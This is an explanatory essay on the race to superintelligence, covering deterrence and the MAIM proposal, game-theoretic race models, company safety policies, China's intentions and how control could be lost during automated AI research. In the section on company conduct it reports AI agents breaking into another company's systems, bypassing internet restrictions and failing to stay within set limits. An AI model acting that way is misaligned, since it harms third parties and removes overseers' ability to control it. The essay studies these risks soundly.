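# The race to superintelligence as a danger in itself, and what deterrence should target

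## What the race to superintelligence is, and what deterring it would mean

The race to superintelligence is a competition between states, and between AI companies, in which each speeds up because it fears that another will build superintelligence first. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and nobody has built it yet. Some strategists regard the race itself as dangerous, because haste makes it more likely that someone loses control of an AI system and because fear of a rival's lead could push a state into attacking. They think deterrence should restrain the activities that lead towards superintelligence, because a threat that takes effect only once a rival has it comes too late.

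Suppose that a government learns from its spies that a rival is a few months away from automating AI research. The rival has attacked nobody and has no superintelligence. The government could threaten now to sabotage the project, or wait to make the threat until superintelligence appears. There is a good case for waiting, because the project might stall, the lead might prove small, and a mistaken attack could be ruinous if the rival has nuclear weapons. But a government that waits may face an opponent it can no longer stop, or may find that the rival has lost control of its own system and endangered both countries. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a March 2025 article in TIME by the proposers of the best-known scheme for such threats, considers a case in which China leads. It argues that if Beijing were on the brink of a superintelligence that could improve itself, Washington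 might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, whether or not Beijing could control what it was building. It predicts that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would reason the same way about an American project.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, a lower bar than superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set the bar for AGI slightly higher, at the level of the most competent humans, and suggest that superintelligence could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, prefer not to use the term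 AGI in policy at all, because AI abilities arrive unevenly. Models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems and still miscount the letter r in "strawberry", so there is no clear point at which observers could agree that AGI had arrived. They recommend watching for particular dangerous abilities instead, including the ability to do AI research without people.

That last ability underlies what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, or fully autonomous research in which AI systems design their successors. It differs from AI-assisted research, where people still lead. In their example, one AI system does world-class research at 100 times human speed, so 10,000 copies of it would, on paper, supply the labour of a million researchers. Their argument would hold with a much smaller speed-up, since even a tenfold one overall would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

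Rival governments have two reasons to fear such a process. One is loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system whose actions matter. The other is that the process works as intended and gives its owner a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to dominate all others, including by neutralising their nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "strategic monopoly" and distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its adversaries with, for example, an AI-built cyberweapon, while their nuclear arsenals still protected them from the worst outcomes. Whether any AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent is disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could thwart such attempts even by a superintelligence. Neither fear depends on superintelligence,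 because people could lose control of a weaker system, and a recursion that levelled off early might still put one state well ahead of its rivals.

The usual explanation for why states would hurry towards something they fear is the security dilemma. A state acts to protect itself, which makes its neighbours less safe. They respond in kind, and all of them end up worse off although none wanted a conflict. Some of this was visible in September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development. According to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, objected that rushing AI safeguards into law would hand the race to China. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told the broadcaster that Beijing saw the calls to slow down as an American bid for technological dominance.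 Xi Jinping had himself warned of a "loss of control" in June.

A race needs at least two competitors, however, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China has joined in. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its own limits on chip exports. They worry that China may start racing if it comes to believe American talk of a race. This matters for deterrence because a threat meant to restrain China could give it a reason to start racing if it is not already doing so.

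### Deterrence, compellence and preventive attack

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making it expect that acting will fail or leave it worse off. Under deterrence by denial, the rival expects to fail. For example, a government that believed saboteurs would wreck its AI project shortly before completion would have little reason to fund it. Under deterrence by punishment, the rival might well succeed but expects to suffer afterwards, for example through sanctions or attacks on other things it values.

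The distinction between punishment and denial matters more for superintelligence than for most prizes. A government convinced that superintelligence would let it dominate the world might risk almost any punishment, particularly if it thought a superintelligence would shield it. Denial is a better way to deter such a government because it takes the prize away, but it works only if saboteurs can stop the project and the government knows they can.

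Compellence, a term the American economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, means making a rival stop or undo something it has already begun. It is generally harder than deterrence because the rival has to back down in front of its own public, write off money it has spent and drop plans it has announced. A deterred state only has to do nothing, and it can always claim that it never meant to act.

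Much of the talk about deterring the race runs into this difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that powerful corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects" that aim eventually at superintelligence. Demanding that a rival give up the pursuit altogether is therefore compellence, but demanding that it not take a particular new step, such as handing AI research over entirely to AI systems, is still deterrence. "Deter the pursuit" can mean either policy, and the more modest one, deterring a particular step, is more likely to work.

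A preventive attack uses force where deterrence only threatens it. The attacker wants to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and strikes before the rival threatens to strike. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, forestalls a blow that seems imminent. In the early 1960s, US officials discussed a preventive attack to cripple China's nuclear programme. Deterrence succeeds when nobody attacks. If it fails and a state carries out its threat against an AI project that has harmed nobody, that is a preventive attack, and the target will probably respond to it as one.

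### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them. The argument starts from the two fears described above, that a rival will lose control of its project or will keep control and become dominant. Either outcome would endanger other states, so they have a motive to stop the project. They also have the means, which range from covert interference to, at the extreme, physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think that no state could hide or protect a large project well enough to be safe from all of these. A government that understands its position will expect sabotage before completion and will not make the bid. This is mostly deterrence by denial, but the proposal also includes some deterrence by punishment,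 through threats against assets unconnected with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a description of the situation great powers are already in, which states need only recognise and maintain, and they deny that they are advocating attacks. They do not want the standoff to be permanent, but hope it would buy time to use AI to develop more capable AI slowly, under multilateral supervision.

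The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to use nuclear weapons first because the other would retaliate with its own. Both arrangements depend on each side remaining vulnerable to the other. The nuclear superpowers came to preserve this vulnerability deliberately, limiting their defences against each other's missiles in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Hendrycks and colleagues want comparable understandings against hardening, which means protecting an AI project against espionage and sabotage. In their account, MAIM would add a second shared vulnerability to the nuclear one rather than replace MAD.

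The analogy is weakest on timing. Under MAD, a state promises to retaliate after a nuclear strike, which is hard to mistake for anything else. Under MAIM, it has to strike first, because after the event it fears there may be nobody able to carry out the sabotage. It therefore has to judge what a project will become from whatever its spies can find out, and it may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

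*Superintelligence Strategy* does not settle on one term for the deterrent it proposes. Its abstract refers to "preventive sabotage" and its conclusion to "a retaliatory response". Preventive sabotage can count as retaliation only if pursuing dominance is already an offence before it has produced anything, and whether states should treat that pursuit as an offence is the point in dispute.

### Three meanings of "destabilising"

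Hendrycks and colleagues describe the projects they would target as "destabilizing". The word can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse. A project may raise the chance of war, because a rival fears being dominated and considers striking while it still can. It may speed up competition, because rivals respond with more money and fewer checks. Or it may raise the chance of an accident that harms everyone, above all a loss of control.

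A project can do one of these things without the others. A well-run programme in a secret bunker might carry a low risk of accident and still alarm foreign militaries. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, President Trump called it a "wake-up call", which suggested a need to compete faster, but a better chatbot would hardly justify an attack. A reckless laboratory in a country with no hope of dominance could lose control of its system without ever looking like a military threat.

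These dangers also call for different remedies, and a threat that is justified against one may aggravate another. A threat of sabotage, for example, might slow a hasty project and so make an accident less likely, while making war more likely. Showing that a project is destabilising in one sense also does not establish that it is destabilising in the other two.

### How near the matter is

By late November 2026 no company was known to have started a full intelligence recursion, but at least one had moved towards it. On 5 November the nonprofit evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before, and that most of the acceleration came from AI itself, although human researchers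 remained in control. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and noted its finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training new models by itself, in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Later that month Alexandr Wang, one of MAIM's three proposers, warned that superintelligence was very close. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) linked his warning to a proof of the 167-year-old Riemann Hypothesis by an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude, the company's AI model.

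Forecasts differ by some twenty years. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would sooner dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, gives superintelligence within a year. Christiano, who until this year was head of safety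 at the US government's main AI agency, expects much faster gains within a year or two (*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026).

The agreement among the faster forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them rely on the same partly redacted report. Lifland and colleagues call it their biggest source. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the acceleration they now infer from the report had a probability below 4%. They may well be right to have changed their forecast, but a government can't use a forecast that shifts so far so quickly to decide how long it can safely wait. Their 2027 date also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, whereas deterrence would aim to cause a slowdown.

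### Two questions

Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of the race: that a rival gets ahead, that the competition causes a war, and that humans lose control of AI. A government confident of winning could dismiss the first, but war or loss of control could come before anyone had finished and ruin the leader along with everyone else. The claim that the race is dangerous in itself, whoever wins, therefore depends on those two dangers. Its defenders also have to show that competition makes them more likely than if the same technology arrived slowly. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, by contrast, argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead would improve safety, because the leader could use part of it to work carefully.

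Even if the race is dangerous in itself, it does not necessarily follow that threats should target the pursuit of superintelligence. Threats may fail to stop a dangerous activity, or make it worse by driving it into secrecy. Rendall and colleagues fully accept the danger but hope to address it through co-operation on AI safety, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break any treaty that is not backed by force. The pursuit also includes much ordinary activity, from building data centres to improving coding assistants, and no state could credibly threaten to attack all of it. A threat against only the very last step would be more credible but might come too late. Anyone who wants to deter the pursuit has to find a point in between, early enough for stopping to help and distinct enough for both sides to recognise.

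## Why competitors accept a higher risk of losing control

A developer that guards against losing control of its AI moves more slowly, because it has to test each system, release it in stages and sometimes wait while researchers work out what they have built. With no rivals, it could weigh the delay against the harm the delay might prevent. When it has competitors, waiting also risks losing first place to a less careful developer. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, have tried to work out how much risk each competitor will accept.

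### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model, still used in later work, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

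Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, which runs from 0, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader wants to be as careful as it can without letting the other team overtake. Its lead in capability is Δ, its safety level is s and the enmity between the teams is e. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. Doing so by the smallest possible margin gives it an expected payoff of almost s − Δ, its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win gives it an expected payoff of s(1 − e), the leader's chance of success multiplied by what that success is worth to a rival. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s(1 − e)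 ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety level at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of a disaster is 80%. If the enmity is only 0.4, the safety level rises to 0.5 and the chance of a disaster falls to 50%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 in this second case, the other team could overtake it with a level just under 0.6. Winning that way would be worth just under 0.6 to the other team, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.48 (a 0.8 chance of avoiding disaster × 0.6, the value to it of a safe win by the leader), so it would overtake. When the leader chooses 0.5, both options are worth 0.3 to the other team, so it gains nothing by lowering its safety level to win.

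The chance of a disaster for other leads and enmities is:

| Leader's lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A lead of 0.2 means that the second team would have to give up 20 percentage points of safety to draw level. Nobody has measured the American or Chinese position on such a scale, so these results are not forecasts. The model does show that the risk can be very high even when both teams understand the danger perfectly and neither wants a disaster. Neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

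In the full version, chance gives each team a capability between zero and some ceiling. A higher ceiling means that skill matters more than cutting corners, and this always makes the race safer. When the ceiling is close to zero, skill hardly counts and the only equilibrium is for everyone to abandon precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what the teams know. With a ceiling of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of a disaster:

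| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually add to the danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

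More surprisingly, a team that does not know its own capability has less reason to cut corners, because it cannot tell whether a rival is close. Armstrong and colleagues think AI researchers were nearly in that position in 2013, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If this were generally true, it would complicate both deterrence and arms control, which require states to find out what their rivals can do.

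Later models make the result look less general. According to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, revealing capabilities makes teams compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but may start a race to the bottom if they turn out to be close. *Information in risky technology races* concludes that public knowledge of capabilities seems beneficial at least in the early, uncertain stages, and warns against relying too heavily on any one model, including its own. Even in the original model, openness can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. The original result is therefore a weak basis for keeping governments ignorant of each other's progress.

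### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

The teams in this model can choose how careful to be but cannot stay out of the race. States could stay out, at least in principle, but a common argument is that they never will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sums up this argument as "if we don't build it, then they will", where "they" may be China or another company.

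The argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if neither defects than if both do. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other does and defects only out of fear that the other will. The table gives one state's payoffs in each game. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which sets out the racers' view in order to reject it, and the trust dilemma payoffs come from Katzke and Futerman. Only the order of the numbers within a column matters.

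| The state | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 10 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1 |

In both games a state should race if its rival is racing. If it is sure that the rival will hold back, it holds back too in the trust dilemma, but in the prisoner's dilemma it races anyway, because its payoff is 4 for racing and 3 for holding back. No promise or inspection can help in the prisoner's dilemma unless it also changes the payoffs.

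People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions and arrive at the trust dilemma. An AI that could overwhelm the armed forces of any superpower could also overwhelm the state that built it, so losing control of it would be as bad as anything a rival could do.

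The assumption that the winner gains a decisive advantage also implies a higher risk of losing control. A state gains such an advantage only if its AI improves extremely fast, since slower progress would give others time to catch up or interfere. Such rapid improvement leaves little time to develop new methods of control, and existing ones may not work on a far more capable system. A race makes this worse by drawing money and researchers away from safety.

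Katzke and Futerman describe two further dangers. Rivals might attack the project before it was finished. If it succeeded, the few people controlling the system would have as decisive an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. An American project meant to save democracy from China could therefore end democracy in the United States. A state would have to escape all of these dangers to win the race, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that mutual restraint is better even than being the only state to race.

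The argument that the race is self-defeating does not depend on a particular probability of losing control. It requires only that the combined danger is not negligible, because it also assumes that states care mainly about their own security. A state content with the present balance of power has little to gain from dominance, so even a modest chance of ruin deters it. But if a government values mutual restraint at only 80% of what it thinks world dominance would be worth, it would race even while its rival held back, at any risk of ruin below 20%. That would be a prisoner's dilemma after all. Whether the race is self-defeating therefore depends on what governments want as well as on how dangerous the technology is.

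*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, presents a single model that can produce either game. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development of AGI, and exactly one of them gets there first. The winner receives A and the other country receives B. If both develop at the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than 0.5. If at least one accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the danger of misuse, loss of control or conflict.

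Against a rival that keeps to the normal pace, accelerating is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), the improvement in a country's chance of winning multiplied by the difference that winning makes. If this gain is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the trust dilemma. Suppose, for example, that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. The gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × 8 = 2, and a country's expected payoffs are:

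| The country | Its rival | Cost c = 1 | Cost c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Normal | 7 | 5 |
| Normal | Accelerated | 3 | 1 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 5 | 3 |

When the loss is 1, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, but when it is 3, each country prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it. A country can therefore move from the prisoner's dilemma to the trust dilemma if it comes to believe that an accident would do more harm, that winning matters less, or that accelerating does little to improve its chances of winning. A credible threat of sabotage might convince it of the last point.

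However, fear of an accident is not enough by itself to make a country hold back. In this model, accelerating remains the best response to a rival that accelerates, no matter how large c becomes. One hasty country is enough to impose the whole cost on both, so the other gains no safety by holding back. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies might change if two hasty countries were more dangerous than one.

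The payoffs also determine how much trust a country needs. It should hold back if the probability that its rival will also hold back is greater than the gain from accelerating divided by the cost, c. With a gain of 2 and a cost of 3, it needs to be at least two-thirds sure of its rival. If the cost were 20, a probability of one in ten would be enough. The payoffs that Katzke and Futerman chose for their trust dilemma imply a similarly low threshold of one in nine, which is why they think an agreement could survive even if inspections were far from perfect. That conclusion depends on both governments recognising how bad the alternative is. If Washington puts the cost at 3 and Beijing puts it at 1, Beijing will accelerate regardless, and Washington, knowing this, will do the same.

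Abraham and colleagues also model countries that choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI. While AGI seems far off, the returns from ordinary AI matter most, and they can sustain cooperation if steady development yields higher returns than haste. As AGI becomes more likely in any given round, the prize matters more relative to these returns. If governments believe the recent forecasts of very fast progress, restraint therefore becomes harder, unless the forecasts also make them more afraid of an accident. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, finds that adding risks that build up over time to the model, such as misalignment and misuse, could create conditions for cooperation.

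The RAND model treats the two countries as equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, assumes that one is ahead. Each country either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the harm from a catastrophe is small compared with the fear of losing, both race, especially when they are nearly level. If the harm is very large, both pause. Between these extremes, they may face a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the laggard races in the hope of overtaking. A mutual pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when there is some doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

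Unlike in the RAND report, a state in this model may pause while its rival races if it fears a catastrophe enough. A careful state can still win in this model, so its precautions are not wasted. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of researchers, whose median estimate of the risk of human extinction is closer to 5%. The four outcomes are more useful than the thresholds between them, because the thresholds depend on numbers that nobody knows.

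### How much risk a state would accept

Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led part of the project, told the novelist Pearl Buck years later that he would have stopped the work if the calculated chance had been above about three in a million. He had feared that Germany would build the bomb first, but Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

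Hendrycks and colleagues contrast Compton's limit with the risk officials might tolerate in an AI race. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks's group recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials could come to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Even a 10% risk would be more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

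The two figures are not strictly comparable. Compton was talking about a physical reaction, and his colleagues' calculations indicated that it would not happen. Nobody can calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, so an official who wants to go ahead can always find an expert with a lower estimate. Compton's limit was also one scientist's recollection, and we cannot infer from it what the American government would have accepted.

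A government could accept a 10% risk of disaster without being reckless if it thought holding back was riskier. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government about to build superintelligence. It thinks it has a 90% chance of keeping control and a 10% chance of a disaster that threatens human survival. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as disastrous whether or not China keeps control. If the government cares only about national survival, it will build, because the chance of disaster is 10% if it builds and 20% if it holds back. It would hold back if it thought the chance of China building was below 10%.

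Beijing can make the same calculation. Once it sees an American project under way, it has to assume that its rival's chance of success is much higher than 20%, so it can justify taking a larger risk. Washington then has to raise its own estimate of Beijing's chance of success. The example also assumes that a Chinese victory would be as bad as human extinction, which is an enmity of 1 in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. A government that thought foreign domination terrible but reversible would have a lower enmity and accept less risk.

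Even governments that agreed about what mattered might disagree about what was safe. Rendall and colleagues point to the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for the least cautious of several actors to decide the outcome for everyone. If five well-meaning developers each estimate the risk of the same system, the most optimistic is likely to go first, and it has quite possibly underestimated the risk.

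### Whether a large lead buys time for safety

The best argument for racing accepts that the danger is real. Aschenbrenner claims that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to improve safety when the work became most dangerous, for example by putting extra effort into aligning AI systems (getting them to do what people intend) during an intelligence explosion. The leader could also use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. If two countries were level, neither could do these things.

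The model supports his view of a secure lead. At an enmity of 0.4, a leader 0.1 ahead runs a 75% risk, but one 0.4 ahead runs none. It can take every precaution, because the second team would rather see a careful rival win than skip enough precautions to overtake it. At an enmity of 1, the lead has to be much larger, enough that the second team could not catch up even by abandoning all precautions.

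Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report another argument that racers use, which supports Aschenbrenner's. Researchers may need to study very capable systems, and use them as assistants, to learn how to align them. If so, a long pause with today's models would achieve little, and it would be better to reach the dangerous stage early, with time to spare.

But the leader in the model has its lead from the start, whereas a state that tries to gain one affects its rival in the process. Suppose the lead and the enmity are both 0.4, so there is no risk of disaster. The leader then announces a drive for permanent superiority. Its rival puts more money into AI and the lead shrinks to 0.3, while enmity rises to 0.6. The chance of disaster is now 50%. If the lead had also risen to 0.6, the chance would still be zero. Racing for a lead therefore makes the world safer only if the lead grows at least in step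 with the enmity it causes, and we can't use game theory to predict whether it will.

Katzke and Futerman give reasons to doubt it. Spies could steal a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and so wipe out much of a lead at little cost. Even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. If the leader prevented theft, its rival might attack instead. The rival would have less reason to attack if it thought it could still win, but in a race that close the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

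A state can also widen its lead by slowing its rival down, as the United States has tried to do by restricting chip exports. In the model, this is just as good for safety as speeding up its own work, as long as it does not raise enmity. Sabotage would also widen the lead, but it would be much harder to carry out without raising enmity.

A government might not use its lead as Aschenbrenner hopes. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has declared its aim of "global AI dominance" while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. They also find it unclear how Washington would get Beijing to accept its safety regime without intimidating or overthrowing the Chinese government. In the model, every team dislikes disasters equally, but a leading team that thought the danger was exaggerated would see no reason to use any of its lead for safety.

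### What companies have done

Competition between AI companies allows a rough test of the theory. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company promises to have in place as its models become more dangerous. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 does not. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

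This is close to the leader's rule in the model, where caution depends on the size of the lead. It is reasonable in that a company that believes itself more careful than its rivals might make the world less safe by stopping, because one of them would then finish first. But every company can make this argument, and in a close race none of them has a significant lead, so nobody pauses when the risk in the model is highest.

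Some of OpenAI's earlier conduct also fits the theory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the company disbanded its "superalignment" team in 2024 and that, according to press reports, it had broken a promise to give the team's work 20% of the computing power it had secured.

OpenAI's behaviour in the summer and autumn of 2026 fits much less well. After its agents broke into another company's systems, it announced in August that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, by its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after another incident, it said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month,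 Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits OpenAI set for it.

OpenAI did all this with strong competitors close by, although the theory predicts that it would press on. One explanation is that the model includes only one kind of harm, a final disaster that ruins everybody. A real company can also have smaller accidents that drive away customers or bring lawsuits and investigations. Much of that harm falls on the company itself, so caution may make commercial sense even in a close race. Abraham and colleagues similarly suggest that minor accidents could cause a public backlash and stall development, so that rushing no longer improves a developer's chances of finishing first.

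OpenAI may also have given up little by pausing, since two weeks is a short time even in this industry and a company can shelve a product while continuing the research behind it. The pauses are good evidence that competition doesn't eliminate all caution, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't reduce caution, because nobody knows how long OpenAI would have stopped if it had had no rivals. A state might also behave differently, because a government running a secret project has no customers to lose and can hide its smaller accidents.

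### Whether China is racing

Americans who want to race usually see China as the opponent. Whether China is racing depends partly on how a race is defined. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country races if its main aim in developing frontier AI is to reach AGI before anyone else. By this definition, a government could spend enormous sums on AI to raise productivity or modernise its army without racing. They judged in 2025 that no such race had yet begun.

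Rendall and colleagues have similar doubts about China, partly because they do not see it talking or acting as though it meant to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race and concludes that the story of a Chinese bid for lasting dominance through superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they lobby and stand to gain if the government treats AI as a contest. Rendall and colleagues compare these companies with interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats in the past, though they accept that some of the people making the case believe what they say.

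At least one large Chinese company, however, has named superintelligence as its goal. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan for reaching it, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used his announcement to argue that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. But a company's plan is not a national strategy, and Wu had customers and investors to impress, as American executives do when they talk the same way.

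China may also have less to gain from coming first. Abraham and colleagues mention signs that it focuses on spreading AI through its economy, while the United States focuses on building the most advanced models. In their model, a country that expects to do well by adopting technology invented elsewhere sees little difference between A and B, so it has less reason to accelerate. That would change if Beijing concluded that the first country to build superintelligence could keep everyone else from using it or use it to disarm them.

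The evidence of an intent to race is clearer for the United States. In 2024 a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI, the government's 2025 AI plan had "Winning the Race" in its title, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. However, the United States has also loosened its chip controls, which is evidence against such an intent.

On balance, the public evidence that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence is weak. This is not strong evidence that it is not racing, because a government with such a programme would have good reason to hide it, although Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide a project of that size for long. Some of the danger from haste would remain even if China were not racing, because American companies are competing with one another. Whether China is racing matters more to anyone considering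 threatening it, because a government in a trust dilemma that is still undecided could read the threat as a sign that Washington had already decided to race.

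## How control could be lost before superintelligence exists

In the game theorists' models, disaster can happen at only one point, when the winner finishes its AI. But a developer could also lose control earlier, of a system well short of superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Automated AI research could move too fast for people to check, a society could hand over so many decisions that it can no longer take them back, or someone could deliberately release a dangerous system, which a malicious person might do with or without a race. A more mundane possibility drew attention in 2026, when agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) did things that their developers had not authorised and nobody had told them to do.

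Restraining the race would help prevent such failures only to the extent that competition causes them. One useful question about each failure is what would happen without rivals.

### How an intelligence recursion could outrun oversight

A recursion starts with a system that can do all of an AI researcher's job. The system designs a successor, the successor designs another, and before each step somebody has to judge whether the new system is safe to put in charge of the next. Hendrycks and colleagues give several reasons why that judgement could fail. Present safeguards are not very reliable, so the first system may already have a fault. Testing the later stages at full scale would risk the disaster that the tests are meant to prevent. New kinds of fault also appear as systems change, so a method that controls one generation may not control the next. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the task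 to steering a large institution that can drift from its mission. They think that people who start a recursion at full speed will very probably lose control of it, though they give no calculation to support this.

A small risk at each step accumulates. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 2% chance of having a serious fault that the checks miss. The chance that this happens at least once is about 18% after ten generations and about 45% after thirty. The real risk could be lower if the same research also improved the checks, or higher if a faulty system helped write the tests for its successors.

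Faster AI development leaves less time for each safety check. If a new generation of AI takes six months to develop and the whole process then becomes ten times faster, the next generation takes about 18 days. A safety review that needs three weeks would then take longer than developing the next generation. The developer can shorten the review, give it to AI systems, or pause the research until the review is done.

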